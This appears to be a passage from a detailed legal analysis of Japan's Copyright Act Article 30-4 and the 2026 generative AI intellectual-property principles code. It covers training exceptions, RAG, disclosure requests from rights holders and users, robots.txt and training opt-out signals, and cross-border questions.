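The subcommittee intensely debated whether the proviso covers competition from outputs that copy nobody's expression. Suppose the games studio's model floods the market with new pictures in the illustrator's style, and she stops getting commissions. According to the main view in the General Understanding, this loss does not count under the proviso, because copyright does not protect style. But there were "a certain number" of opinions that it could. On that view, the owner's "interests" in the proviso can include more than losses caused by infringement.

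Ueno says the more cautious members' view made it into the main text only on this point. Echi and another scholar, Toshiya Kaneko, have argued elsewhere that training aimed at one creator may damage future sales of her works and so fall under the proviso. Echi is therefore less favorable to developers than his position on data analysis might suggest.

Ueno disagrees for three reasons. He argues that copyright does not protect the interest harmed by imitation of a style. He says Article 30-4 undisputedly covers reverse engineering, and he doubts that the proviso would apply just because someone used the ideas they found to write a competing program. He also fears that a broad proviso would discourage people from developing specialised models.

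Ueno's first argument partly assumes its conclusion, since the dispute is about which interests the proviso protects. The comparison with software is stronger, although a programmer who studies a rival's product usually still has to write the competing one, whereas an image model can produce substitutes almost without limit. The text of the proviso doesn't settle the matter. Ueno's view gains support from the statement that the article covers uses that do not normally harm copyright owners, but lawmakers added the proviso partly for uses they could not foresee.

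Ueno also argues from the law's history. Before 2018, the exception for data analysis excluded only databases made for people who carry out such analysis. The 2018 reform was meant to widen the exception, and a committee of the Diet's upper house resolved that uses already covered should stay covered. Ueno concludes that, for those uses, the proviso should basically apply only to databases of that kind. The subcommittee did not adopt this limit and noted that the proviso might also apply in other cases.

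Industry bodies differ just as widely. JEITA, which represents electronics and IT companies, responded to the draft in 2024 by supporting the existing framework and asking for clarification. At the April 2026 hearing, the AI company ABEJA went much further in presenting the case of eleven start-ups. According to the minutes, it argued that copyright has an inherent limit at the training stage, where works deserve no more protection than measurements or footage from a fixed camera. That argument is hard to reconcile with the proviso, which protects copyright owners even when nobody intends to enjoy the works. A developer can infringe copyright by copying a database that is sold for analysis, but not by collecting temperature readings.

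At the same hearing, publishers' organisations asked that developers train on works only under licence. Article 30-4 does not require this. The subcommittee also thought it would be hard to justify a compensation scheme within copyright law, because training does not normally harm the interests that the law protects. It supported further discussion of ways to encourage payment through the market.

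The commercial broadcasters assumed that developers need permission before using works to build generative AI whose output people use for enjoyment, but did not say which words in the Act supported this. Such a rule would cover most models intended to write fiction or make pictures, music or video.

Article 30-4 is about enjoyment of the thoughts or sentiments expressed in "that work", meaning the work that the developer copies. According to a footnote in the General Understanding, wanting to enjoy what a model generates does not by itself give a developer a purpose of enjoying the works used for training. Suppose a company trains a model on a hundred police dramas, aiming to generate new ones that take none of their expression. The company still meets the article's condition about purpose, even though the audience will enjoy the new dramas.

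The broadcasters are right about a developer that wants its output to contain expression from their programmes. Applying their premise to other developers would require a large change in the law, because much of generative AI would lose the exception. The broadcasters could instead argue that the proviso applies because the new dramas draw away their viewers, but this conflicts with the subcommittee's main view on competition.

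### Which facts decide a case?

The table follows the subcommittee's main view. The last column shows what a creator would need to learn. She knows what she sells and can keep a record of the blocks on her own website, but the developer's purpose and sources are usually much harder for her to discover.

| Situation | Inside or outside Article 30-4? | Fact on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| General training on a broad collection of open web pages | Normally inside | Purpose: whether the developer wanted to reproduce expression from the works |
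| Additional training to make a model reproduce a few works | Outside | Purpose: what the developer wanted the model to output |
| Additional training to imitate only a creator's style | Inside, though some members disagreed | Purpose: whether the developer wanted only the style; for the dissenters, also the market for the creator's work |
| RAG intended to provide only facts from documents | Inside | Purpose: whether the company wanted answers to contain the documents' expression |
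| RAG intended to show short extracts | Outside, but Article 47-5 may permit it | Purpose: whether the extracts are minor and incidental to the results |
| RAG intended to reproduce substantial passages | Outside, and normally outside Article 47-5 too | Purpose: how much of the works the company wanted to show |
| Copying a database sold for analysis | Outside | Source and market: whether the data came from a database on sale for analysis |
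| Crawling free pages when the publisher sells a database of them for analysis | Possibly outside, for the database only | Source and market: which pages the developer collected, and whether together they copy the database's creative selection |
| Ignoring robots.txt where nobody sells or plans to sell the data | Probably inside | Market: whether a sale for analysis exists or is likely |
| Getting round a block where a sale for analysis is likely | Possibly outside, for the database only | Access block and market: whether the developer bypassed the block, and what shows that a sale is planned |
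| Collecting works from a known pirate site | Not outside for that reason alone; responsibility for infringing outputs is more likely | Source: which site the developer used, and whether it knew about the piracy |

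## What does the code ask companies to disclose?

Often only the developer knows the facts that decide a case under Article 30-4, such as which websites its crawler visited. The code asks companies to disclose some of this information. Principle 1 asks them to publish an outline. Principles 2 and 3 ask them to answer individual questions about whether a particular web address was in the training data. Rights holders can ask under Principle 2 if they are in legal proceedings or preparing for them, and users can ask under Principle 3 if their output resembles existing content.

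Several mistakes in the Cabinet Office's provisional English translation change the meaning. For those passages, the Japanese text the study group approved on 18 August 2026 is a better guide.

### Which companies does it cover?

The code applies to AI businesses, which may be developers or providers. A developer builds a generative AI system and offers it to the public. A provider builds such a system into an app, product or other service and offers the result to the public. For example, a company that adds someone else's image generator to its photo app is a provider. An individual can be an AI business too, and it doesn't matter whether the service makes money.

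The Japanese definition of "the public" covers either unspecified people or a large number of specified people. It is narrower than the English translation, which includes "specific groups" and so suggests that any group of customers would count. Under the Japanese definition, a service for three named clients would probably be excluded, while one with fifty thousand registered subscribers would be covered.

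A company with no head office in Japan still counts as an AI business under the code if it offers its system or service to Japan. A system or service meets this test if Japanese nationals can use it, so the code covers most chatbots and image generators on the open internet.

The code does not cover people who only do research and development and offer nothing to the public. In principle, it also does not cover contractors who handle one part of the work for an AI business, such as collecting data or testing a model.

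The code also leaves out closed systems built on a client's own data. In its main example, a contractor uses a company's data to adapt a general-purpose model to that company's internal work. The code counts neither the contractor nor the company as an AI business, even if the company then offers the system to its customers as a chatbot. This exclusion applies only if the system generates content solely from the company's data. Watanabe Masayuki, a lawyer at Miyake & Partners, urges caution about this condition in his seminar slides *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (2026). In an ordinary RAG system, the underlying model also contributes to the answer, and its maker trained it on other people's material.

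The code normally covers systems for a particular industry. If a company adapts a general-purpose model for, say, architects and sells it to several firms, it counts as an AI business, but it only has to respond about what it added. The code assumes that the maker of the general-purpose model will disclose the rest. If that maker has not accepted the code, most of the training data may go undisclosed.

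The code exempts an industry-specific system if it is extremely unlikely to produce infringing content. One example is a system whose output almost never lets anyone perceive the creative expression of an existing work. Another is a system that almost always produces only statistics or inferences to help people make decisions. Watanabe thinks credit scoring and demand forecasting systems could qualify, but that a tool for writing text or drawing pictures would be unlikely to. The code also exempts a system that several firms in an industry build from their own pooled data and don't share with others.

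At the August meeting, Ueno, who also sits on the study group, asked why a general-purpose service that avoided infringing output should not be exempt too. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat mainly had in mind AI for robots and other machines, which it expected companies to develop industry by industry. It feared that a wider exemption would let businesses avoid the code. A company offering a general-purpose image generator therefore probably cannot avoid the code by filtering its output. A developer also cannot avoid it by releasing a model as open source, because the secretariat deleted a proposed exception for open-source software after both businesses and rights holders questioned it.

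The code covers only AI systems offered to the public, which leaves out some cases that matter a good deal to creators. For example, Article 30-4 does not protect the games studio that trains a model to reproduce the illustrator's fox. But if only a few of the studio's own artists use the model, the code does not apply, even though the public sees the pictures in the game.

### Principle 1: an outline for everyone

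An AI business that follows Principle 1 posts an outline on its corporate website, or an equivalent site, where anyone can read it. The English translation addresses this principle to "service providers", but the Japanese applies it to developers as well. The first part of the outline deals with transparency:

| Subject | What the outline should cover |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and version; release date and revision history; architecture and design, including third-party licences and the hardware and software needed; terms of use; training method |
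| Training data | Types of data, including data for RAG; private datasets, whether from crawling or from third parties; public datasets; data from other sources; any use of synthetic (artificially generated) data, and its purpose |
| Crawlers | Purpose; period of collection; names or identifiers; any third-party crawlers |
| Accountability | How far the company can trace decisions about developing, providing and using the system; who is responsible; how the parties share responsibility; how the company responds to people affected; what it documents |

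In the second part, the company reports on its measures to protect intellectual property. The code lists nine:

- Adopt principles for protecting intellectual property, make clear who is responsible, review both at least once a year and publish a summary.
- Avoid infringing other people's intellectual property when using data, including in training.
- Use crawlers that respect paywalls and machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt, publish these practices for each crawler, and announce changes.
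- Keep training logs for a certain period.
- Try to avoid crawling pirate sites.
- Take technical measures, as far as possible, to prevent infringing output.
- Use digital watermarks, C2PA (a technical standard for recording where content came from) or similar methods, as far as possible.
- Tell users not to use output that appears to infringe someone's rights.
- Run a contact point for rights holders, make its requirements as clear as possible, and keep records of responses.

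The third item is about crawlers obeying the paywalls of other people's websites. This is clear in the Japanese, but the English version could be read as asking AI companies to put up paywalls.

Watanabe points out that Principle 1 calls for companies to disclose the status of these measures. A company whose crawler ignores robots.txt could therefore provide the requested information by disclosing that fact, although he advises it to consider whether it also owes an explanation. Few companies would want to admit this publicly, which may put some pressure on them to change their crawlers.

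The code does not specify how long a company should keep its training logs. A footnote cites the government's general guidelines for AI businesses, which call for keeping logs within reasonable limits, given the amount and content of the data. A company that deletes its logs too soon may be unable to answer later questions under Principles 2 and 3.

### How much detail is an outline?

The government published sample disclosures with the code, and the code refers companies to them for how much detail to give. In the English version of these samples, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, the entry for types of data reads "Text, images, audio, video", and the entry for web crawling reads only "Conducted".

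A manga artist reading that would learn that the company crawls the web and that its data includes images, but not which sites it crawled, how many pages it took or whether it collected manga. The sample entry for private datasets gives a licence agreement as their source but names neither the licensor nor the works. The description of training refers to "trillions of tokens" (words or fragments of words) and would fit most large language models.

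Some of the sample entries are more specific. They include spaces for the name of a public dataset and of a company that supplied data. The crawler entry lists the name of each crawler, including those run by third parties, and the date it began collecting. With that information, the manga artist could search her website's access records for visits by the crawler. To deal with pirate sites, the sample company reviews information from public bodies, excludes sites where appropriate, and exchanges information with rights holders' organisations.

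The Japanese version says the samples are for reference, and a company is free to publish much more. But it would be hard to criticise a company for writing "Conducted" when the government's own sample does so. The samples are also the closest thing to an official template, because the code provides for a reference form for companies and the secretariat told the study group that it regarded the samples as that form.

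A company that cannot disclose an item should give its reason. The samples include only one example, in which a company has licensed a model from a third party but will not name it. The company cites a contractual duty of confidentiality and adds that the matter is at the core of its business. In August, Okumura asked for more examples, including some for Principles 2 and 3. The secretariat said it would work on this, possibly through a list of frequently asked questions.

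The code also asks people not to criticise a company immediately just because it has withheld some items. This request is awkward because damage to a company's reputation is almost the only sanction. The code still allows criticism of a company that gives a bad reason or withholds most of the outline.

### Principle 2: questions from rights holders

Suppose the illustrator finds that a public image service generates pictures very like her fox. A request under Principle 2 would go like this:

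1. She checks that she qualifies. She must be engaged in a lawsuit, mediation or other legal proceedings to protect her own rights or legally protected interests, or be preparing for them. The principle covers most kinds of content, including films, music, manga and games. Her lawyer can also make the request.
2. She explains why she qualifies. She does not have to prove it, but her reasons must be good enough for the company to believe her.
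3. She states what she will use the answer for, and pledges not to use it for anything else.
4. She supplies the reference URL, such as the address of the page where she posted the fox, and explains why she is asking about it.
5. The company checks whether the reference URL is in the data it used for training, validation and similar purposes. It only has to do this if it can easily access and check the information.
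6. The company answers. There is no fixed deadline, but it should try to respond promptly, within a reasonable period.

This principle gives an illustrator no right to an answer if she is only curious whether a company trained on her work, or if she wants to negotiate a licence but is not considering legal proceedings.

Much depends on the word "easily", which the code does not define. A developer with a searchable list of the domains it crawled could check the illustrator's address in minutes. One that kept only the cleaned text and images might say it had no practical way to check. A company can therefore reduce the number of questions it has to answer by keeping fewer records, and the request in Principle 1 to keep logs does little to discourage this.

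The illustrator cannot ask whether the fox picture itself was in the data, because footnote 2 to the code excludes this question. Footnote 3 does the same for Principle 3. Okumura found the footnotes hard to follow and asked in August whether they meant that a company only checks for the URL and does not look for similar content. The secretariat confirmed this.

The answer may be less precise than the URL she supplies, because in the code's typical example the creator gives a page's address but asks only about the website's domain. A "yes" might mean only that the company collected something from her site. If someone had reposted the fox elsewhere and the company crawled only the repost, the answer for her own page would be "no".

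It is less clear whether she could ask about documents in a RAG database. Principle 2 does not mention RAG, but it uses the same Japanese phrase as Principle 1, "training and validation, etc.", and Principle 1 expressly includes RAG data under that phrase. Principle 2 is therefore best read as including it too. That reading would help the walking bloggers whose essays a travel assistant looks up, since the model may never have trained on those essays.

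The company behind the image service may have built it on someone else's model and know little about the training data. If it is a provider and cannot answer, it should name the model's developer. The English translation mistakenly applies this rule when "the requesting party" is an AI business, while the Japanese refers to the party that receives the request. The code does not ask the provider to pass the question on, so the illustrator has to send the developer a new request. If the developer has not accepted the code, it may not answer her.

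The illustrator faces a further difficulty if she plans to sue the company she is asking, because the code leaves the company to consider its response in light of its litigation strategy. In August, Okada Jun doubted that companies would volunteer much when a dispute was under way or imminent. The secretariat replied that it was also thinking of cases where the defendant is someone else, such as a business that used the image service.

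### Principle 3: questions from users

Principle 3 is for people who have generated something and are worried about using it. Suppose a designer at an advertising agency generates an image of a fox for a poster, then comes across a very similar fox on an illustrator's website. Nobody has complained, but before the poster goes to print, she would like to know whether the site was in the training data.

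She sends the company the picture and the prompt that produced it, to show that she is the user. She also gives the address of the illustrator's page, her reason for asking, and what she will use the answer for. The company then checks whether that address is in its data, again only if it can do so easily. A provider that does not know whether the address is in the data should name the model's developer.

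The designer has to make a broader pledge than the illustrator. She promises to use the answer only for the purpose she stated, and not for litigation, mediation or alternative dispute resolution. The Japanese text refers specifically to filing a lawsuit or applying for the other procedures, so it is not entirely clear that the pledge would stop her from using the answer to defend herself if the illustrator sued, provided that doing so was within her stated purpose.

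Watanabe reads the pledge as a way to keep the two principles separate, so that people collecting information for a claim use Principle 2. Without the pledge, the illustrator could generate a fox herself and then ask as a user, without showing that she was preparing legal proceedings. She can still do this under the code, but only if she promises not to sue on the basis of the answer.

A "yes" gives the designer a good reason to choose another picture, but a "no" doesn't rule out that the company collected the same picture of the fox from a different address.

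### Fees, limits and response policies

Under both principles, a company may charge a fee or limit the number of requests in a given period to prevent abuse. The fee or limit must not discourage people from asking or make them give up. The code sets no amounts, and a fee that a publisher would hardly notice could put off an amateur illustrator.

The code encourages companies to publish a policy on how they will handle requests. When writing it, they may consider technical problems, costs and the purpose of the request. Under the Japanese text, the policy may also aim to avoid an excessive burden, but the English translation omits this phrase. A company could presumably use its policy to limit how far it searches old datasets, as long as people can still get a meaningful answer.

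### What counts as an explanation?

When filings opened, Google and ABEJA chose to explain why they would not answer individual questions. The rules for Principles 2 and 3 distinguish between several reasons that a company might give:

| Reason | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| The company has no system for answering yet | Only if it also says when it expects to have one |
| Answering is technically impossible | Yes, if it gives the necessary grounds |
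| The answer would reveal trade secrets or sensitive safety or security information | It can be, but the company should first give the request sincere consideration and discuss it |
| Answering would cost too much | Hardly, on its own, according to the secretariat |
| The company's terms of service exclude or restrict such answers | Only if it also explains why it has those terms |

At the August meeting, a member speaking for start-ups asked how far a small business could rely on lack of money as an explanation. Secretariat officials replied that the clause on technical impossibility covered only technical impossibility, and that cost alone would be difficult to accept. They compared the code to other social norms that businesses have to meet while making a profit. But they said a company's individual circumstances might matter if the necessary technology were so expensive that only a few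 companies could effectively obtain it. A start-up could therefore still cite cost, but it would have to argue that answering was close to impossible.

The exception for trade secrets and for safety and security information applies to all three principles. Okada Yōsuke, a member who spoke from the position of AI businesses, asked whether disclosure was "technically" impossible if it would make a company lose its technical lead over competitors. The secretariat considered such a case closer to a trade secret, which is a separate ground for not disclosing. A company worried about competitors should therefore cite the trade-secret exception rather than claim that it cannot search its data.

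The code does not define technical impossibility or specify whether a company can claim it after deleting the records it needed to answer. But such a company should at least have to explain under Principle 1 why it did not keep its logs, and a reader could then judge that explanation together with the claim of impossibility.

The rule on terms of service is meant to stop companies from accepting the code and then using their terms to avoid following it. If a company's terms restrict disclosure so much that it is not really carrying out a principle, it owes an explanation that goes beyond citing the clause, even if it has declared that it accepts the code.

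Watanabe suggests that a company citing technical impossibility should explain what information it cannot check, the technical reason, and what it can check instead. Watanabe also suggests that a company relying on trade secrets should still describe its data in general terms and provide a contact point. The code itself only tells companies to take care that users and rights holders can fully understand their approach.

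### How does a company file?

A company first uses its website to publish its acceptance of the code and its statement on each principle, then emails a short form to the secretariat. According to Akinai, a company that has difficulty publishing on its own site can have the Cabinet Office host the material.

The filing form asks for the company's name, its representative, a contact person and the addresses of the relevant web pages. The secretariat confirms that the company is in business and that the pages are online. It then adds the company to the public list without reviewing what the pages contain, and keeps the other details on the form private.

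If a company changes its disclosures after the yearly review, it should announce the update. The code contains no penalty for missing a review, giving a poor explanation or failing to answer a request, and no procedure for removing a company from the list. Being listed therefore shows only that an operating business has published something about the code. A creator has to read the company's linked statement to find out whether it answers questions about its training data.

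## Does the code change what Article 30-4 permits?

The code does not change what Article 30-4 permits. Neither the Japanese text that the study group approved on 18 August 2026 nor the Cabinet Office's English translation of the adopted code mentions the article or the Copyright Act. Article 30-4 is part of an Act of the Diet, and the government cannot narrow an Act by publishing a voluntary code.

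The omission was probably deliberate, because three organisations had asked the government to deal with the article in the code. They spoke at a hearing on 21 April, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026), the minutes of that meeting:

- The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted a statement that the code does not affect the exception.
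- The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) wanted the code to give a company some credit if it could explain that its use fell within Article 30-4.
- The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, thought foreign companies were reading the exception too broadly. It wanted the government to remind them that training is illegal if it has an enjoyment purpose alongside the analytical one.

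The secretariat adopted none of these requests, but it did add a statement that the code is not legally binding, which BSA welcomed in August. BSA lost little, since the sentence it requested would only have confirmed what was already true. CODA has more reason to be disappointed that the warning was left out, because foreign companies are more likely to read the code than the General Understanding.

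### Why disclosure and legality are separate

A company can train a model lawfully without disclosing anything about its data. Suppose the Osaka company sells its customer-service model to the public. It copied the cook's noodle essays only to extract patterns of language, which Article 30-4 permits. If it never accepts the code, publishes nothing about its data, and ignores the cook when she asks about her blog, it still has not infringed her copyright. Even if it had accepted the code, she could not ask a court to enforce Principle 2.

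A company can also disclose everything and still infringe. Suppose the games studio turns its fox model into a public app and accepts the code. Its outline names the illustrator's website as a source and describes the additional training, and when she asks whether it used her site, the studio promptly confirms that it did. But it trained the model to reproduce her fox. In the subcommittee's view, Article 30-4 does not cover that training, so the studio still needs her permission even though it disclosed what it did.

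One measure in Principle 1 does refer back to the law, calling on AI businesses not to infringe other people's intellectual property when they use data, including in training. In its January 2026 comment, BSA asked the government to delete this measure or exempt lawful training, arguing that the wording suggests training itself can infringe copyright. But training can infringe, as the fox model shows, and lawful training needs no exemption because it already complies with the measure.

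JIPA wanted to soften the same item so that companies would only have to do what they could, since it is often hard to judge whether a use infringes. That would have made the code more lenient than the law, which does not excuse copying even if it was hard to avoid. The government left the item unchanged.

### The protective measures compared with the law

The code's other measures go beyond the Copyright Act's requirements to varying degrees. Some also help a company stay within Article 30-4 or show that it did.

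| Measure | Does the law require it? | What following it does for a company | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid crawling pirate sites | Not in general | Reduces the risk of responsibility for infringing outputs | General Understanding |
| Obey robots.txt | Not in general | Helps it stay inside the exception where a sale of the data is likely | General Understanding; the Act has no general opt-out |
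| Respect paywalls | Sometimes | Avoids breaking laws on access controls, and often contracts | Statutes; how they apply to crawlers is analysis |
| Keep training logs | No | Helps it prove that it met the exception's conditions | The Agency's checklist |
| Block infringing outputs | The law bans infringement but does not prescribe filters | Helps show that it had no enjoyment purpose, and reduces responsibility for outputs | General Understanding and checklist |

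The code's provisions on pirate sites go beyond what Article 30-4 requires. Japan has no general rule against training on pirated copies, although knowingly using them makes a business more likely to be liable for infringement, according to an official summary of the General Understanding. Japan does forbid people to download works they know to be pirated, but that rule limits the exception for private copying and does not mention Article 30-4.

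The request is also fairly weak, since companies only have to "work to avoid" such sites. One respondent quoted in the Cabinet Office's consultation summary said this would leave readers unsure whether a company had avoided them, and asked that companies disclose whether they had crawled any. JIPA asked public bodies to compile a list of sites to avoid. Such a list would make it easier for companies to comply and harder for them to say they had not known about a listed site.

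For paywalls, the code mostly repeats existing duties in two cases. Article 113 of the Copyright Act treats bypassing certain technical access controls, such as encryption, as infringement, except where this does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A separate law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, for example with someone else's password.

Many paywalls are weaker than this. For example, a newspaper's server may send the whole article to every visitor, with a script that hides most of it behind an invitation to subscribe. A crawler that doesn't run the script gets the full text without breaking encryption or using a password. Neither law is likely to forbid this, and the crawler's operator may never have agreed to the newspaper's terms. Under the code, the crawler should still respect the paywall, so the code is probably stricter than the law here.

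Article 30-4 does not require training logs, though they can help a developer prove that it met the exception's conditions. In the consultation, one respondent wanted companies to keep the data permanently because problems could emerge at any time, while another wanted to delete the code's item on logs. The code refers to a "certain period", which leaves the retention time largely open. A careful developer already has a reason to keep logs, but one that copied a database sold for data analysis may prefer not to have a record of it.

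**Infringing outputs.** The Copyright Act does not require companies to install filters. If a service produces the illustrator's fox, she has the same right to stop the copying whether or not the service had a filter. But under the General Understanding, effective filters make a court less likely to treat the company, rather than the user, as the infringer. BSA says many developers already use filters and restrict prompts, so this measure adds little to what they already do.

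Article 30-4 does not require the watermarks, warnings to users or contact point for rights holders that the code requests, so a company can ignore all of these requests and remain within the exception.

### Robots.txt

Robots.txt is a plain text file that a website's owner places at the top level of the site. It names crawlers and lists the pages each may or may not visit. For example, an illustrator could let a search engine's crawler visit her whole site but tell an AI company's crawler to stay out of her gallery. The file does not block access, so an operator can ignore it and have its crawler fetch the pages anyway. The technical standard for robots.txt, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

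The code and the Act differ most on robots.txt. A robots.txt file matters under Article 30-4 mainly where it helps show that the site's owner plans to sell the pages as data. Under the code, companies should use crawlers that obey robots.txt whether or not the site's owner sells anything.

For companies that obey robots.txt, the code amounts to a voluntary opt-out. This opt-out is weak because a company can stay out of the code, or accept it and disclose that its crawler ignores robots.txt. An illustrator could not sue for copyright infringement merely because a company had broken its promise to obey the file.

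The code also makes robots.txt easier to use, because Principle 1 asks for crawlers' names to be published, and an owner has to know a crawler's name to refuse it without refusing the rest. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association told the April hearing that some crawlers ignored its members' robots.txt files, some operators did not reveal their crawlers' names, and some AI companies got members' articles through other businesses. Publishing the names would solve only the problem of unnamed crawlers, although the request to disclose third-party crawlers might also help with indirect collection.

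A site that blocked Google's, Apple's or Microsoft's crawler to refuse AI training also risked disappearing from search results, because each company uses the same crawler for both purposes (Okada Yuka [岡田], 2026, *AI学習は拒否、検索クロールは維持……Cloudflareの新機能「AI学習の不許可」 Google、Apple、Microsoftが対応*). On 15 September 2026 Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a setting that refuses training but still allows crawling for search. Apple and Google already supported it, and Microsoft planned to by early 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon run separate crawlers for search and training, so a site can block the training crawler and still allow the search crawler.

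### The shared training signal

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each said they would support a shared signal about AI training, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026). Until then, site owners had to write separate rules for each company's crawler. An Anthropic employee who works on standards submitted the proposal to the IETF the same day.

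To use the new signal, an owner adds one entry to robots.txt, with a label for AI training where a crawler's name would normally go. "Disallow" under this label refuses training and "Allow" permits it, so a publisher could refuse training on its whole site except its press kit. If an owner does not use the label, companies assume the owner has expressed no preference.

The signal covers only what a company does with a page after fetching it, so an owner who wants to keep a crawler out still needs the older kind of rule. Of those uses, it covers only training that changes a generative model's learned parameters. Using a page in RAG does not change those parameters, so the signal would not help a newspaper whose main complaint is about AI search.

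The companies plan to start at different times:

| Company | Plan, as of 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support within the next few months |
| Google | Support in 2027; it will also apply a refusal to its own training control, Google-Extended, unless the site has set that separately |
| Microsoft | Support from 1 February 2027, with settings for individual pages that override robots.txt |
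| Anthropic | Had begun work, but expected to need time to cover all its services |

The proposal had no formal status at the IETF when ITmedia NEWS reported on it. The proposal lets a company give its own controls priority over the shared signal, or agree on different terms with a site by contract.

In January, BSA had warned that the code might conflict with international work on such signals. That now looks unlikely, since the companies chose to use robots.txt, which the code already names as an example of the instructions that crawlers should obey. But the code asks for crawlers that follow machine-readable instructions, while the signal is about training on pages that a crawler may legitimately fetch for search. A company could argue that its crawler obeyed every instruction about crawling, even if the company later trained on the pages against the owner's wishes. This would go against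 the purpose of the measure, and the secretariat could rule it out in the FAQ it said it would work on.

The signal does not create a legal opt-out in Japan. A developer that ignores it can no longer say it was unaware of the owner's wishes, but an owner's objection does not by itself trigger the proviso. The signal is probably weaker evidence of a planned sale than a block on crawling, because any owner can refuse training in two lines of text without intending to sell anything.

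### Does disclosure override the freedom to analyse?

One respondent to the consultation argued that disclosing crawlers would in effect take back what Article 30-4 allows. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the respondent asked the government to delete the request for crawlers' names and identifiers, and to state that the code did not override the "freedom of analysis" under the article. The summary does not give the reasoning, but the concern is presumably that owners will block crawlers once they know the crawlers' names, and that developers will then lose access to material the Diet meant to let them analyse.

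BSA argued more broadly that lawmakers had created the exception to keep transaction costs and legal uncertainty from holding back AI, and that companies obeying the law should be able to expect no additional requirements. It thought "comply or explain" would create new uncertainty. Others in the consultation thought the public list of companies would make the code compulsory in practice.

The best argument that the code doesn't change what Article 30-4 permits is that the article only limits copyright. It lets a developer copy a page without infringing, but it doesn't require the page's owner to give the developer access, or entitle the developer to crawl the site anonymously. Owners could already refuse access before the code existed. A developer that accepts the code, publishes its crawler's name and gets blocked still has the same permission to copy any work it can access.

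The objection has some merit as a point about policy. If most large developers accepted the code and obeyed robots.txt, copyright owners would gain much of the control that an opt-out would have given them, without a vote in the Diet. But companies would be complying by choice and could stop. BSA's premise that training involves no enjoyment is also too broad, because the subcommittee thought that some training does have an enjoyment purpose. The exception doesn't cover such training, so the code can't restrict any freedom that developers have under it.

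Many creators made the opposite complaint, that the code does nothing about training without permission. Shimbun Akahata called it a gutted regulation that left the protection of rights behind. Some respondents to the consultation said creators were closing social media accounts and deleting posts to keep their work out of training sets. Another wanted a rule against using websites for training or RAG when their owners object. One rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning, arguing that a person has a limited memory and lifespan, while a model can retain statistical features of huge amounts of material.

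This complaint is correct about the code, because a company can follow it in full without asking an illustrator for permission or paying her. However, a non-binding document cannot remove a permission in the Copyright Act, so people who want training to require a licence need to persuade the Diet to amend the Act.

Some also hope that disclosure will lead to licences indirectly. The newspaper association told the April hearing that publishers cannot see how AI companies use their articles, and that companies have little incentive to sign contracts while they can collect material without permission. It expected transparency to help with the first problem and so bring more agreements. I put limited weight on this because the second problem comes partly from Article 30-4. A developer that may lawfully copy an archive for free has little reason to pay for it, even after disclosing the copying.

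### Models trained abroad

The code and Article 30-4 apply to different sets of companies. The code covers a company based in Japan if it serves the public, wherever its customers are, and a company based abroad if it offers its service to Japan, wherever it trained the model. Article 30-4 matters only when Japanese law governs the copying. The code therefore covers an American chatbot that people in Japan can use, even if all the copying for training took place on a server in Oregon. An American company that trains a model on servers in Osaka and does not offer it to Japan may rely on Article 30-4, but the code does not apply to it.

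Several legal sources help to determine which country's law governs the training:

- **The Berne Convention.** Under Article 5(2) of this copyright treaty, the law of the country "where protection is claimed" governs the extent of protection. Courts commonly take this to mean the country where the use happened. Japanese courts have applied the provision to claims for injunctions.
- **Japan's Act on General Rules for Application of Laws.** Article 17 generally applies the law of the place where the result of a wrongful act occurred. Japanese courts have used the rule on torts for copyright damages.
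- **The General Understanding.** On the subcommittee's view, collecting the data from a server in Japan makes Japanese law more likely to apply.

Under these sources, American law probably governs copying in Oregon. The illustrator could argue that she suffered the loss in Japan, but a court would more likely look at where the copying took place. Server location is not always decisive in Japanese law, however. In March 2025 the Supreme Court held that a video service with servers in the United States had infringed Japanese patents, because the system in substance operated in Japan. It is uncertain whether that reasoning extends to copyright, and training that ended before anyone in Japan used the model has a weaker connection with Japan than the video service had.

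Article 30-4 might still matter in a Tokyo lawsuit over training done abroad. Article 22 of the Act on General Rules bars a damages claim under foreign tort law if the same facts would not be a tort under Japanese law. A developer could argue that Article 30-4 would have permitted its copying in Japan, and that the illustrator therefore cannot recover damages in Tokyo even if the copying was unlawful where it happened. This argument is an inference from the statute, and a court might not accept it.

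The code does little to clear up the uncertainty. Principle 1 asks for a crawler's name, purpose and period of collection, but not where it ran or where the company stored the copies. Under Principle 2, a company could confirm that the illustrator's site was in its data without telling her enough to know whether Article 30-4 applied. The question is simpler for outputs, because Japanese law would probably govern a copy of her fox that someone generates and posts in Japan, wherever the training took place.

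### Could the code have indirect legal effects?

A non-binding document can influence how courts and officials apply binding rules. The code is only a few months old, so the rest of this section is analysis based on general law, except where it describes a statute or a decided case.

When a copyright owner claims damages for negligent infringement, a court might use the code as evidence of the precautions a reasonable AI company takes. Japanese courts have relied on non-statutory documents before. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a doctor is presumed negligent if they depart from the instructions in a drug's package insert without good reason and this causes harm.

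The code is a weaker standard than a package insert, because it expressly allows companies to depart from it and explain why. A company's own statement could be more damaging. Suppose an image service says publicly that it filters out infringing pictures, then turns the filter off to save money, and the model starts producing the illustrator's fox. The statement would help show that the company foresaw the problem and knew how to prevent it.

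One respondent to the consultation expected disclosure to make companies and their directors more likely to escape liability. This is plausible if a company describes controls it really operates. Disclosure would not protect the company from an injunction, which does not require negligence.

Breaking the code is unlikely to be a tort in itself. In a 2011 case about North Korean films that Japanese copyright law did not protect, the Supreme Court held that using such works is not a tort unless it harms some legally protected interest other than the exclusive use of the work. By analogy, if Article 30-4 permits a developer to train on an illustrator's work, the illustrator could not easily establish a tort just by showing that the developer ignored robots.txt.

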